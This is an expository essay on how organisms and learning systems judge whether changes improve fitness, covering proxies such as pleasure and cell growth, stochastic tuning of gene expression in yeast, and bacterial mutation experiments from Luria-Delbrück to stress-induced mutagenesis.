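# How an organism or a learning system can judge whether a change improves its fitness

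## The problem: fitness cannot be read from inside

In evolutionary biology, an organism's fitness is its expected reproductive success in the environment where it lives. Organisms change all the time as animals pick up new habits, cells shift the activity of their genes, and mutations alter what parents pass on. Some of these changes improve fitness, many make no difference, and a good number reduce it. An organism that could tell which was which would have a large advantage. Since the nineteenth century, biologists and psychologists have asked how any organism manages this, given that reproductive success comes late and depends heavily on luck. Designers of learning programs face a related problem whenever the result they want is slow or expensive to measure.

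The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied learning by putting hungry cats in boxes they could open from inside. In one such box, the door opens when the cat turns a button. The cat claws at the gaps, bites at whatever it can reach and eventually happens to turn the button, which it has never done before. The cat then gets out and eats. Something in the cat has to determine whether it turns the button again the next time it is in the box or goes back to clawing.

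Turning the button is a *candidate change*, an alteration that the animal could keep or drop. A shift in gene activity, a mutation or an edit to a program can also be a candidate change. The cat's *internal evaluator* is the part of it that produces a signal of how good its state or its latest change is. That signal tracks food and freedom, not how many kittens the cat has. Food and freedom serve as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for fitness or for some other objective that nobody can measure in time. *Divergence* occurs when a change raises a proxy but leaves the objective unchanged or lowers it. *Outer selection* is the slow process that keeps or removes whole animals, along with their internal evaluators.

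The cat needs a proxy because it has no direct signal of its own fitness. Such a signal would seem to be the ideal way to judge a change, since fitness is what counts in evolution.

### One life is one toss of the coin

Fitness is hard to judge from inside partly because it is an expectation, and a count of offspring is only one outcome. Philosophers of biology usually illustrate this with identical twins that live in the same place. Lightning kills one before it breeds, and the other has young. Most philosophers conclude that the twins were equally fit and differed only in luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a wide consensus that fitness is a probabilistic disposition. It is comparable to the fragility of a glass, which is present even if the glass never breaks.

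In *Fitness and the Twins*, Sober (2019) agrees that fitness differs from actual reproductive success, but he doubts the example in which lightning kills one of two twins, since even animals standing side by side are not in quite the same spot. He argues that an individual lives only once, and that estimating its fitness from that one life is like tossing a coin once and announcing its chance of landing heads. A trait's fitness is easier to estimate because many individuals carry the trait. If someone tosses a thousand different coins once each, the share of heads falls close to the coins' average bias, with a standard deviation of at most 0.016, compared with as much as 0.5 for a single coin. Sober allows two exceptions for individuals, though neither is much use to an animal judging its own fitness. An animal with a gene that will certainly kill it before maturity has a fitness of zero,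 and a researcher could estimate an animal's fitness well enough by raising a great many clones of it in identical environments.

Suppose that an animal leaves two surviving offspring on average, and that a new habit raises the average to 2.1, a gain of 5%. Suppose also that offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern of independent random events, in which the variance equals the mean. The noise in one animal's count, measured by its standard deviation, is then about 1.4, some fourteen times the gain. An animal with the habit will leave more offspring than one without it about 42% of the time, fewer about 38% of the time, and the same number about 20% of the time.

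Chance alone makes a total of about N offspring vary by roughly √N. A 5% gain equals two standard deviations, enough for an observer to be reasonably sure of it, when 0.05N = 2√N, which gives N = 1,600. At two offspring per lifetime, that is 800 lifetimes, and it assumes that the observer already knows the old average exactly. If the observer has to estimate the old average from a comparison group, each group needs about 1,640 lifetimes, for some 6,700 offspring in all, and the observer would still miss a real 5% gain about half the time. Offspring numbers in nature often vary more widely than a Poisson distribution, which raises these figures further.

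Outer selection still works despite this, because the effects of a trait add up over thousands of lives in a large population, generation after generation. A 5% advantage is enough to spread a trait through the population, even though the individual can't detect it.

The delay between an act and its effect on fitness makes the problem worse. Under Thorndike's account of learning, a result strengthens an act only if it follows closely. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) asks the reader to imagine four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds (a little over eight minutes) after the cat turns the button. He writes that the cat would learn the first box fastest and would almost certainly never learn the last. A cat's pregnancy lasts about nine weeks, and months more pass before anyone could tell whether the kittens will breed.

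In those months the cat does thousands of other things. Working out which of many simultaneous changes caused a rise or fall in a signal is the problem of *credit assignment*. Thorndike observed a version of it inside the box. If the cat nudges the button with its nose while mainly clawing at an opening, its escape does less to make the nudge a habit. The right movement can miss much of its credit even when food arrives at once, and a litter born the next spring provides almost no evidence about whether pressing the button helped.

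### Descendants, relatives and the life not lived

Even an animal with a perfect record of its own offspring would be counting the wrong thing. A bird that lays more eggs than its neighbour can end up with fewer descendants, if the chicks split a fixed supply of food and all of them starve. Variation from year to year matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which one type leaves two offspring every year, and another leaves one in odd years and three in even years. The average is two in both cases. But lineages grow by multiplication, and after ten generations the steady type has 2 × 2 × 2 and so on, or 1,024 descendants, while the variable type has 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 and so on, or 243. (The entry prints 512 for the steady type, which is nine doublings.)

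Brandon's definition of expected fitness therefore starts from the average number of offspring and subtracts a correction for variance:

A*(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) Qᵢ − f(E, σ²)

Here O is the organism, E its environment, Qᵢ a possible number of offspring, P(Qᵢ) its probability and σ² the variance. Brandon calls f a dummy function because nobody can write it down before knowing the details of the particular case. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a more general definition in 2013. It takes every line of descent an organism might have, averages the logarithm of the line's size weighted by each line's probability, and finds the growth rate per generation as the number of generations goes to infinity. An organism certain to leave one offspring is then fitter than one with an even chance of leaving none or two, since the second organism's line will almost surely die out eventually. This definition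 avoids many of the older counterexamples, but an animal could hardly consult it, because it depends on every possible line of descent over endless generations.

An organism's *inclusive fitness*, a concept introduced by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, also includes its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. Fromhage and Jennions (2018) write it as Σ r·Δn in *The Strategic Reference Gene*. For each individual in the sum, r is its relatedness to the organism (1 for the organism itself, one-half for a full sibling), and Δn is the number of offspring that individual gains or loses because of the organism. A bird that helps its full sister raise two more chicks than she would have raised alone adds as much to its inclusive fitness as if it had raised one extra chick of its own.

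The words "than she would have raised alone" are important here. Theorists disagree about exactly which offspring to count. Hamilton excludes any offspring an organism owes to its neighbours' help, and most theorists follow him. Fromhage and Jennions include those offspring, which critics say counts help twice, once for the giver and once for the receiver. They reply that a gene's effect is the organism's inclusive fitness minus what it would have been had an experimenter stopped that one organism from expressing the gene. Both methods require a number for something that never happened. The bird can see its sister's brood of five, but not the brood of three that the sister would have had without help.

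In psychology, *Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) argues that no individual can observe the link between an action and its effect on fitness within a lifetime, because the link is a statistical pattern that shows up over many generations. A general-purpose learner therefore could not discover it by paying attention to its own fitness.

Sober points out that someone can also judge a coin without tossing it, by examining the coin and the way it is tossed. If the coin is symmetrical, they can reasonably call it fair. An internal evaluator works in a similar way, responding to present features of the body and its surroundings, such as sugar on the tongue or damage to the skin, that correlated with reproductive success in the past. Sober rightly warns that an organism's fitness is much harder to judge by inspection than a coin's bias. An evaluator that relies on a handful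 of features will often be wrong, but it can produce a result while there is still time to act.

### Pleasure and pain as the judge

Feeling is the oldest candidate for the internal evaluator. Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argued that evolution must have made pleasure and pain roughly trustworthy. He took pleasure to be a feeling that a creature tries to bring about and keep, and pain to be one that it tries to get rid of. If harmful acts felt good to a species and beneficial acts felt bad, its members would keep doing what harmed them and avoid what helped them, and the species would soon die out. The surviving species must therefore be those in which agreeable feelings, on average, went with acts that maintain life. Spencer thought that evolution tended to make this match perfect.

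The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick focused on the words "on the average". He granted that a tendency to enjoy something harmful is a handicap, but an animal may survive with it if other advantages outweigh the harm. Spencer himself admitted that civilisation had badly disrupted the link between what people enjoy and what does them good. Sidgwick added that a developed nervous system might bring keen pleasures that do nothing to help an animal survive, provided its survival was otherwise secure. His example was the leisured classes. He knew of no evidence that a cultivated man with varied and intense enjoyments outlives one with a dull routine.

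Sidgwick's argument is the stronger one. Spencer's argument rules out a creature that finds everything harmful pleasant and everything beneficial painful. It is much weaker against a single misplaced pleasure, because selection acts on an animal's traits together. Such a pleasure can last indefinitely if it reduces fitness only slightly, or if it comes with a nervous system that is useful in other ways. So there is reason to expect internal evaluators to be right about the things that killed or sterilised many ancestors, but no particular reason to expect this for other things.

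By the 1890s the question was about mechanism. In *A New Factor in Evolution*, the psychologist Baldwin (1896) asked how an organism secures the adaptive changes among the many it might undergo in its lifetime. His answer, which he called organic selection, applied Darwin's logic within a single lifetime. A child learning to write makes many movements near the required one and gradually retains the slight successes, because it cannot produce the right strokes by willing them and would never hit on them by pure chance. Pleasure keeps a successful movement going, as Spencer had already said. It also comes with a general surge of activity, so the child produces extra variants close to whatever just worked. Pain drains energy and reduces movement.

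Baldwin's account is weak on how an organism judges a change. He writes of conditions that are "pleasure-giving and beneficial" as though the two always went together. Batali and Grundy (1996) single out this phrase in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. They point out that pleasure and pain are not features of the physical world that an animal could detect, and that the capacity to feel pleasure in response to the right things is itself a considerable evolutionary achievement.

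Thorndike's law of effect holds that when satisfaction closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the response becomes more firmly connected with that situation, and that discomfort weakens the connection. He defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour alone, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often works to attain or preserve. This definition does not mention benefit, so whether satisfying things are good for the animal is a question of fact. Thorndike thought that they roughly are. Food for the hungry and sleep for the tired fit the rule, but excitement, overeating and drunkenness are exceptions, and he called them "very common and very potent satisfiers of man". He also noticed that many things of great use to the species leave its members indifferent or even annoy them.

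Thorndike also had a theory about why learning can harm the learner. Learning consists of changes in the connections between neurones, and he suggested that each neurone keeps the connections that favour its own life processes at that moment and weakens those that hinder them. A morphine habit would then be good for the neurones in the short run but bad for the man. Thorndike offered this as a provisional hypothesis and had no means of testing it. The general idea holds up better than the physiology. If one part of an animal determines which changes are kept, what that part responds to may not be what benefits the whole animal. Learning then helps the animal only to the extent that its inherited organisation makes the two match.

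### Where the evaluator comes from

Suppose an animal could learn what to find satisfying. A young animal might start with no preference between two berries and come to like the more nourishing one better. Its taste evaluates the berries, but a second evaluator must have guided the learning by judging that the change in taste was an improvement. If the animal learned that evaluator too, there must be a third. Batali and Grundy, who went on to simulate populations in which such evaluators evolve, conclude that the regress must end in at least one evaluator that the animal did not learn.

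A young animal can acquire detailed preferences by copying its elders, but imitation cannot be the original source of all its preferences. Baldwin emphasized what he called social heredity, the handing down of habits by example and instruction. To learn this way, an animal must already have tendencies that determine whom and what it copies. Either it was born with those tendencies or it learned them, and if it learned them, the same question arises about what guided that learning.

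The regress argument requires only one unlearned evaluator somewhere in the system, so an animal could still learn nearly all of its particular likes and dislikes. The argument also doesn't settle what the unlearned evaluator responds to. That could be something as narrow as sweetness or, as the theorist J. H. van Hateren proposes, an internal estimate of the organism's own fitness. An innate evaluator can also be wrong. Batali and Grundy require only that its evaluations correlate at least somewhat with the real consequences for fitness, and they rely on selection to produce that correlation. An animal whose evaluator favours damaging acts will tend to perform them, and so will be less likely to pass on its genes, including those that built the evaluator.

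Richard Dawkins reached the same conclusion in an argument against Lamarckism, the theory that offspring inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life. The usual objection is that offspring don't inherit such characteristics, but Dawkins raised another that would hold even if they did. Most of what a body acquires over the years is damage, so a lineage that passed on broken legs and smallpox scars along with hardened soles and suntans would get steadily more decrepit. Inheritance of this kind could improve a species only if something separated the improvements from the injuries.

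Acquired improvements also need explaining. A barefoot runner's soles thicken with use, although friction usually wears things thin, as it does a car tyre. Skin thickens because, among the runner's ancestors, those whose skin happened to respond to wear in this way did better. The useful acquired character depends on earlier selection among undirected variations, meaning changes whose usefulness did not make them more likely to occur. Mutations can be more frequent at some places in the genome, and X-rays raise their rate, but on Dawkins's account they have no general bias towards improving the body.

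Dawkins applies the same reasoning to learning. Animals learn to avoid what hurts, and this benefits them only because the things that hurt are generally the things that injure. A puncture wound is painful only because the brain makes it so, and a brain could conceivably enjoy wounds and find nourishing food disgusting. In the wild, animals with such brains would die before they left many descendants. Dawkins thinks breeders could probably still produce a line of them by protecting them from injury and providing enough veterinary care.

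## Yeast cells that find the right gene activity by trial

A yeast cell has thousands of genes, and its health depends on how active each one is. A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, which the cell then uses to make a protein. For familiar changes in conditions, such as one sugar running out and another appearing, the cell has evolved proteins that detect the change and turn the relevant genes up or down. The cell doesn't need to evaluate this response, because the response already went through outer selection in the cell's ancestors.

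But a cell can also end up somewhere none of its ancestors lived, such as a dish containing a synthetic drug. It has no evolved program that leads to the pattern of gene activity best suited to the new conditions, and its existing programs may do harm. Mutations could rewire those programs if the population survived for long enough. In *Stochastic tuning of gene expression enables cellular adaptation*, Freddolino, Yang and colleagues (2018) proposed a faster route called stochastic tuning, in which a cell changes the activity of its genes at random and reinforces the changes that improve its health.

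This has three requirements. First, gene activity has to vary at random, which it does, because cells copy many genes in irregular bursts. Second, each gene needs a local record of whether its activity last went up or down. Histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, could hold this record, because copying a gene changes the chemical marks on them. Third, every gene has to receive a signal of whether the whole cell's health is improving or declining. Freddolino and colleagues hypothesize that this signal, which would be the cell's internal evaluator, might come from mTOR, a group of interacting proteins that responds to nutrients, energy and stress.

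### One signal for a thousand genes

The proposed rule for each gene is:

ΔEₜ = k × sign(ΔFₜ × ΔEₜ₋₁) + η

Here ΔEₜ is the gene's next change in activity, ΔEₜ₋₁ is its previous change, and ΔFₜ is the change in the cell's health that followed. The sign function gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The constant k sets the size of the step, and η is a random nudge up or down. Freddolino and colleagues use "fitness" and "health" interchangeably for F, but the cell's present health is a proxy for its fitness.

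Suppose a cell is healthiest when a certain gene's activity is 10, and its health is minus the distance from that value. The activity is now 6, so health is −4. Let k be 1, and ignore the noise after the first step. A random burst raises the activity to 7, and health improves to −3. Both changes are positive, so their product is positive, and the activity rises by another 1, to 8. It keeps rising until it overshoots to 11 and health falls. The product is now negative, so the activity comes back down, and from then on it moves back and forth between 9 and 11. If the first burst had lowered the activity from 6 to 5, health would have fallen too. The product of these two negative changes would have been positive, so the activity would then have risen.

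Suppose one gene is too quiet and another is too active. By chance, the first goes up by 1, the second goes down by 1, and health improves. Both genes receive the same positive signal, but the rule multiplies it by each gene's own last change, so the first gene goes further up and the second further down. Both moves are correct, although the rule uses no information about what either gene does.

Credit assignment is harder when only one of the changes was an improvement. Suppose both genes are not active enough, the first by 8 and the second by 2. Health is now minus the straight-line distance from the best pair of values, −√(8² + 2²), or about −8.2. The first gene goes up by 1 and the second goes down by 1, which leaves them 7 and 3 short, and health improves to about −7.6. Because health improved, the rule repeats both changes, even though lowering the second gene was a mistake.

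Without noise, the cell never corrects this mistake. The shortfalls become 6 and 4, then 5 and 5, then 4 and 6. Then health falls and both genes reverse, and the shortfalls keep swinging around 5 and 5 forever. Because the genes always move in opposite directions, the cell can't use the signal to separate their effects. The random term η breaks this pattern by eventually sending both genes up in the same step. Health improves, and the rule then tends to keep raising both.

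With a thousand genes, the signal for any one of them is very weak. If every gene matters equally and takes an equal step in a random direction, the shared signal pushes a given gene the right way only about 51% of the time. That slight bias can still add up over many steps, as a small advantage does over many lives under outer selection. When Freddolino and colleagues simulated a thousand genes starting from random activities, the cell's health rose and the genes settled close to their best values.

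The simulated genes, though, received the exact change in health with no delay, whereas a real cell takes time to turn RNA into protein and protein into growth. The team therefore built a more realistic simulation with these delays and tested it on a single gene that started out eight times too active or too quiet. After about 83 simulated hours, tuning left the cell much healthier than random changes did for most of the randomly drawn settings. The team thinks that in real cells, evolved programs control most genes and tuning matters mainly for the few that hold back growth.

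### Starving yeast and the URA3 gene

To test the idea, Freddolino and colleagues needed yeast that depended on a gene but had no evolved way of turning it up. They chose URA3, which codes for an enzyme that cells use to make uracil, a component of RNA. In a strain that lacked the gene, they inserted a copy behind an artificial promoter. A promoter is the stretch of DNA that controls how often a cell copies the gene next to it. Most of this one was a random sequence, and they had removed every recognisable site where yeast's regulatory proteins could attach. They then put the cells on plates without uracil and added 6-azauracil, a drug that competes with the enzyme's normal target, so that a cell needed a lot of the enzyme to grow.

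On ordinary plates, yeast forms visible colonies within a day or two. These cells divided at most three times and then stopped. Over the following days and weeks, colonies kept appearing from roughly one cell in a thousand, although the cells had been expected to starve.

The rate depended heavily on the promoter. It was about one in ten with the natural promoter of the HSP12 gene, whose activity is very noisy, and about one in 100,000 with the least successful synthetic promoter that worked. With another natural promoter, GAL1, fewer than one cell in ten million formed a colony, and those few looked like mutants. Freddolino and colleagues take this as a sign that noise is important. A referee objected that they had not compared noisy and quiet promoters systematically. The researchers replied that most of their synthetic promoters were too weak for them to measure the noise reliably.

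A general rise in gene activity could also have rescued the cells, so the team compared two copies of the same promoter within yeast cells that had two sets of chromosomes. On one set, the promoter controlled URA3, joined to a red fluorescent protein. At the same place on the other, it controlled a mouse gene that the cells didn't need, joined to a green fluorescent protein. As the cells began to grow, the red protein increased relative to the green, and RNA measurements showed the same shift. A regulatory protein that recognised the promoter should have increased the activity of both copies. At least part of the change must therefore have happened at the URA3 copy.

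### Evaluation or luck

Selection among cells might explain all of this, without any evaluation inside the cell. Gene activity could drift at random in every cell, and the few cells that happened to reach a high level of URA3 would be the ones that grew.

Bacteria can adapt in this way. In *Stochastic Switching Induced Adaptation in a Starved Escherichia coli Population*, Shimizu, Tsuru and colleagues (2011) took a gene that the bacterium needs to make the amino acid tryptophan and connected it to a circuit with two stable states, on and off. They moved cells in the "off" state to a medium without tryptophan. In groups of a thousand cells, the first cell took about 8.6 hours on average to switch on, or 0.00012 switches per cell per hour. In well-fed cells, which had less need to switch, the rate was 0.014, over a hundred times higher. Large numbers of cells made up for the slow switching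 during starvation. At the same setting of the circuit, every group of 1,000 cells recovered, but only half of the groups of 100 did.

Random changes can also speed up adaptation when cells pass them on. *A Model of Epigenetic Inheritance Accounts for Unexpected Adaptation to Unforeseen Challenges* (Osmanović, Rabin and Soen, 2025) describes a simulated population whose members pass changes acquired during life to their offspring. The model controls random changes separately from changes directed towards a lower death rate. Directed changes helped the population recover faster from a sudden shift in the environment, but so did random changes if they were small enough. Rapid, heritable adaptation is therefore weak evidence that cells evaluate the changes they make.

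Mutation, the most familiar kind of luck, is easier to rule out in the yeast experiment, though some starving bacteria do mutate more than well-fed ones. Adapted yeast gradually lost its advantage once it had uracil again, whereas an advantage from a mutation should have persisted. Freddolino and colleagues also sequenced eight adapted cultures and looked for mutations near URA3. Only one had a mutation common enough to explain its growth, an extra copy of the gene. This check matters because in similar yeast experiments from another laboratory, the adaptation came mainly from mutations.

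Alternatively, the successful cells may have had plenty of URA3 from the start. *A GRX1 Promoter Variant Confers Constitutive Noisy Bimodal Expression* (2018) describes noisy gene activity as a possible form of bet-hedging that leaves some cells "pre-adapted" to a stress. Freddolino and colleagues found that the reddest 0.5 to 1% of their cells didn't form colonies at a substantially higher rate than the rest. This mostly rules out a head start in URA3 activity, but the cells might differ in less visible ways. *Stable epigenetic states set single-cell activation thresholds in mammalian expression systems* (Costa, Rios-Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports long-lived differences in chromatin, the combination of DNA and its packing proteins, that affected how strong a stimulus each cell needed to turn on a gene. If yeast cells differ in this way, sorting them by colour wouldn't detect it.

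Neither check excludes random switching after the starvation begins, and the tuning theory includes a period of it. When there is a lot of 6-azauracil, a small rise in URA3 activity doesn't change the cell's health, so the rule has nothing to act on. In the team's simulation, URA3 activity then varies at random until it passes a threshold, and only after that can the cell's health guide it. Under either explanation, chance determines which cells reach high enough URA3 activity, and a rate of one colony per thousand cells fits both.

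If luck is the whole explanation, a cell that reaches a useful level of URA3 should pass on roughly that level to its daughters, but if the cell responds to its own health, URA3 should keep rising for as long as that helps. A referee wrote that a direct demonstration of the central claim was missing and asked for a test. Freddolino and colleagues then tracked single cells under the microscope and found that the longer a lineage had been dividing, the more red protein its cells had relative to green.

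They argue that competing hypotheses can't explain this upward trend, but that seems too strong. Cells with more URA3 divide more, and daughters inherit much of their mother's level. The cells with the most URA3 could therefore take over a colony and raise its average without any cell adjusting its own level. Protein can also keep accumulating for a while after a single switch.

The results of an experiment with a much lower dose of 6-azauracil are harder to explain by luck. Within three or four hours, the typical cell had more URA3 protein, while the identical promoter on the other chromosome showed no such effect. A few lucky cells could hardly have multiplied enough in that time to shift the median of the whole population. However, this experiment measured only protein, and the two promoters controlled different genes, so cells might have broken down one protein more slowly. Feedback from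 the cell's health to the gene is still the best explanation of the combined results, though the evidence is indirect.

The referee also worried about timing, because random changes in gene activity usually fade within about one cell cycle, but the colonies took days to appear. The team found that such changes lasted about 100 minutes in well-fed cells and 400 to 1,200 minutes in starving ones. These times are still well short of several days, but the theory requires changes to last that long only after a cell has passed the threshold, when feedback can sustain them.

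Chromatin plays some part in the mechanism. When Freddolino and colleagues deleted GCN5, a gene for an enzyme that adds chemical marks to histones, colony formation fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while survival fell only tenfold. Deleting ASF1, a gene that helps to assemble chromatin, raised colony formation more than tenfold. But random switching could also depend on chromatin, and the experiments did not identify the health signal. Besides mTOR, the candidates include acetyl-CoA and NAD+, small molecules that metabolism produces and that some histone-modifying enzymes need. If either is the signal, a change in metabolism could affect the genes without a separate messenger.

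Research in 2025 and 2026 has extended the idea without settling this question. *Adaptation by stochastic tuning of gene expression in mammalian cells* (Momen-Roknabadi, Oikonomou and Tavazoie, 2025) reports that human cells adapt to the chemotherapy drug methotrexate in a similar way, reversibly and without relying on mutations. Two of the three researchers also worked on the yeast study, so this is not an independent replication. NC State describes a 2026 screen in which researchers attached 80 different chromatin proteins to the same site in yeast. The promoter's activity changed gradually, and a model with a positive feedback loop fitted the results. Tuning would need gradual changes like these, but the experimenters triggered them, and the cells' health played no part. Researchers at NYU Langone Health proposed in April 2026 that a family of proteins called AP-1 helps cancer cells search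 for states in which they can survive treatment, which gives experimenters a more specific mechanism to test.

### Letting growth do the selecting

A cell might not need a separate health signal. Furusawa and Kaneko (2008), in *A Generic Mechanism for Adaptive Growth Rate Regulation*, showed how growth could do the job directly, through a process known as attractor selection. Genes that regulate one another can have several stable patterns of activity. Each of these is an attractor, a pattern to which the cell returns after a small disturbance. In their model, the level of each protein changes roughly as follows:

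change in protein = growth rate × (synthesis − dilution) + noise

A fast-growing cell makes protein quickly and also dilutes it quickly as its volume increases. Together these processes pull the protein back to its stable level, and the pull gets stronger with growth while the noise stays the same. A fast-growing cell therefore keeps its pattern of gene activity, while noise can move a slow-growing cell from one pattern to another until it happens to reach one that supports fast growth.

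Furusawa and Kaneko found this behaviour in all of the thousand random networks they simulated. In their main example, with 96 genes, it appeared only when the noise amplitude was between about 0.01 and 1 in the model's units. With less noise, cells stayed in the first attractor they reached, and with more, they never settled in one.

Unlike stochastic tuning, attractor selection doesn't assign credit to particular genes. The cell keeps or loses a whole pattern of gene activity, and it can find only patterns that its network already contains. Some evidence also goes against the model's prediction that slow-growing cells leave their current state more readily. The starved bacteria that Shimizu and colleagues studied switched about a hundred times less often than well-fed ones. The prediction may fail because the model keeps the noise equally strong when growth stops. A starving cell makes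 little new protein, so its gene activity may have fewer chances to jump.

*Epigenetic Ratchet* (Himeoka and Kaneko, 2020) describes a model cell that doesn't need ready-made attractors. The cell produces a sensor protein at a constant rate, and growth dilutes it. When the cell grows slowly, the sensor builds up past a threshold and lets the chemical marks on a target gene change, partly at random because of noise. Once a change speeds up growth, the sensor falls below the threshold and the marks stay roughly as they are.

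With one published set of values, the equations give about 10,000 units of sensor in a cell that isn't growing and about 99 in one growing at full speed. The threshold is 200, which the sensor reaches at roughly half of full speed. The cell in effect tests whether it is growing fast enough, and the result gives no direction for the next change. In simulations of larger random networks, growth started near zero and rose to about a fifth of the maximum.

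### Where growth and fitness part

Growth is a much closer proxy for fitness in yeast than food is in cats, because a yeast cell reproduces by growing and dividing. A well-fed cell divides every hour or two. In the URA3 experiment, growth and fitness could hardly diverge, because the cells couldn't reproduce at all until they had enough of one enzyme.

A change that speeds a cell's growth now can lower its fitness when conditions change. Genes that protect a cell against salt or heat use up resources, so an unstressed cell may grow faster with those genes turned down. Tuning would reinforce that change, and the growth-based mechanisms would tend to preserve it. *Transcriptional heterogeneity shapes stress-adaptive responses in yeast* (2025) measured both sides of this trade-off in cells under osmotic stress, which draws water out of them. The average cell used only about half of the genes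 that respond to the stress. A small group used more of them, and those cells were fitter under stress but less fit in normal conditions.

A cell guided by its present health would tend to turn the protective genes down until the stress arrived. Evolved programs can avoid this mistake, because ancestors that left themselves unprotected were more likely to die in the next shock. Freddolino and colleagues speculate that tuning also works in familiar environments, making fine adjustments after an evolved program has set gene activity to roughly the right level. If so, a cell would need some limit on how far tuning could turn down a gene that is useful only occasionally.

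Delayed benefits cause a similar problem. The rule penalises a change that harms the cell now and helps it later, unless the cell averages its health over a long enough period. The more realistic simulation compares the cell's mean health in one stretch of time with its mean in the stretch before. A longer stretch can capture slower benefits, but more genes will have changed in the meantime, so it is harder to tell which change was responsible.

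In a multicellular animal, a cell's growth can conflict with the fitness of the whole body. When a tumour cell adapts to a drug, for example, the cell survives and the treatment stops working for the patient. Freddolino and colleagues suggest that tuning may help cancer cells survive chemotherapy, and the methotrexate results are consistent with this.

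## Bacteria under stress: changing more when fitness seems low

In the theory of stochastic tuning, a yeast cell's health signal determines which changes in gene activity continue and which reverse. A cruder signal that reflects only how well the cell is doing at present could also be useful. Most random changes do harm, but a cell that will probably die anyway has much less to lose from them than a thriving one. Many bacteria mutate more under stress, and biologists disagree about whether this is an adaptation or a side effect. Their debate grew out of an older one about whether bacteria can produce the particular mutations they need.

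### Resistance before the virus arrives

When a virus attacks a bacterial culture, the liquid clears as the cells burst, but it often turns cloudy again as resistant bacteria multiply. In the 1920s, some biologists thought that contact with the virus made a few cells resistant. Others thought that chance mutations had already made a few cells resistant, and that the virus only killed the rest. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Luria and Delbrück worked out how to tell these explanations apart by counting the resistant cells in many separate cultures.

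Suppose one cell doubles ten times, giving 1,024 cells. If one of the first two daughter cells mutates to resistance, half of the final culture, or 512 cells, will be resistant. If the mutation happens in the last round of division, only one cell will be. Chance mutations should therefore leave most cultures with few or no resistant cells, and a few cultures with very many. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine that usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a jackpot. If the virus caused the resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant at the end. The counts would then follow a Poisson distribution, with a variance equal to the mean and no jackpots.

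In one of Luria and Delbrück's experiments, 29 of 87 cultures of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* had no resistant cells, 17 had one, and four had more than 200. The mean was 28.6 and the variance was about 6,400. When they took ten samples from a single culture, the mean was 16.7 and the variance was 15, so their counting method had not produced the very high counts.

The share of cultures without any resistant cells also gave a mutation rate. If cultures average m mutations each, the share with none is e⁻ᵐ. A third of the cultures had no resistant cells, so m was 1.1. Each culture contained about 240 million bacteria, which works out at roughly three mutations to resistance per billion cell divisions.

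The jackpots came from mutations that happened before the cells were exposed to the virus, so the usefulness of resistance can't have caused them. It is harder to rule out that exposure also caused a smaller share of the resistance. In *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017) used computer simulations to fit the 1943 counts to three models, in which resistance arose before exposure, in response to it, or in both ways. The response-only model failed to fit the counts. The mixed model did about as well as the model with only prior mutations, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. The 1943 data are therefore too coarse to rule out a mixture, but this result isn't evidence that one occurred.

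Husain, Flagg and colleagues (2026), in *A DNA-barcoded Luria-Delbrück assay resolves mechanisms of adaptation*, used DNA barcodes to measure the distribution in far more detail than before. When they gave the cells a pulse of ultraviolet light, which causes mutations, they could distinguish its effect from that of spontaneous mutation.

Some bacteria do acquire resistance in response to a virus. They use a system called CRISPR, which stores a piece of the virus's DNA in the bacterium's genome so the cell can recognise the virus later. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that about half of bacteria have such systems, but the strain in the 1943 experiments had no working one. With a different strain, the results might have been much less clear.

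### Did lactose cause the mutations that cells needed?

Luria and Delbrück's virus killed sensitive cells so quickly that they had little time to respond. In 1988 the biologist John Cairns and colleagues reopened the question with a slower threat, starvation. The best-studied version of their experiment uses *E. coli* with a broken gene for digesting lactose. The cells can't grow on plates where lactose is the only food, yet colonies that can digest it keep appearing, at rates that seem too high for ordinary mutation. Cairns speculated that lactose directly caused the mutations the cells needed to digest it. *Crossing paths and avoiding catastrophe*, a retrospective on yeast research, describes how geneticists dismissed a similar proposal about yeast in the 1940s.

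*Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* recounts that later experiments, some by Cairns himself, went against his suggestion. Starving cells also acquire many useless mutations, and *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) concludes from this that the mutations are not directed.

Undirected changes can still look directed if only the useful ones leave visible results. *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms* (Hastings, Slack and colleagues, 2004) describes two kinds of cell that manage to grow on lactose despite starting with a broken gene. Some have a mutation that repairs the gene, and others have more than twenty copies of the broken version, which still yields a little of the enzyme they need. On one account, chance duplications let some cells grow slowly, and as the copies multiply, a repairing mutation has more places to occur. Hastings and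 colleagues instead favour the view that amplification and point mutation are separate mechanisms, and that starvation raises the mutation rate.

*Evidence for Retromutagenesis as a Mechanism for Adaptive Mutation in Escherichia coli* describes another possibility, in which random damage to the DNA of the broken gene can cause the cell to make a faulty RNA copy that happens to produce a working enzyme. The cell can then feed and copy its DNA, which turns the damage into a permanent mutation. Damage that doesn't help leaves the cell starving, so the damage doesn't become permanent in this way.

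### How stress raises the mutation rate

In *E. coli*, the best-understood route to extra mutations begins with a break through both strands of the DNA. Fitzgerald and Rosenberg (2019), in *What is mutation?*, report that about 1% of growing cells have such a break, and that an unstressed cell usually repairs it accurately by copying from an intact chromosome. A protein called RecA coats the exposed DNA at the break and can trigger the SOS response to DNA damage, which stops the cell from dividing and increases its supply of error-prone polymerases. These enzymes can copy damaged DNA but make more mistakes than other polymerases.

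These enzymes cause many mutations only when the cell's general stress response is also active. Starvation, cold, acid, antibiotics and several other conditions can trigger this response, which increases the activity of about a tenth of the cell's genes. Nobody knows exactly how it makes repair less accurate. It may give the error-prone enzymes a larger role or reduce the supply of other enzymes that normally correct copying mistakes.

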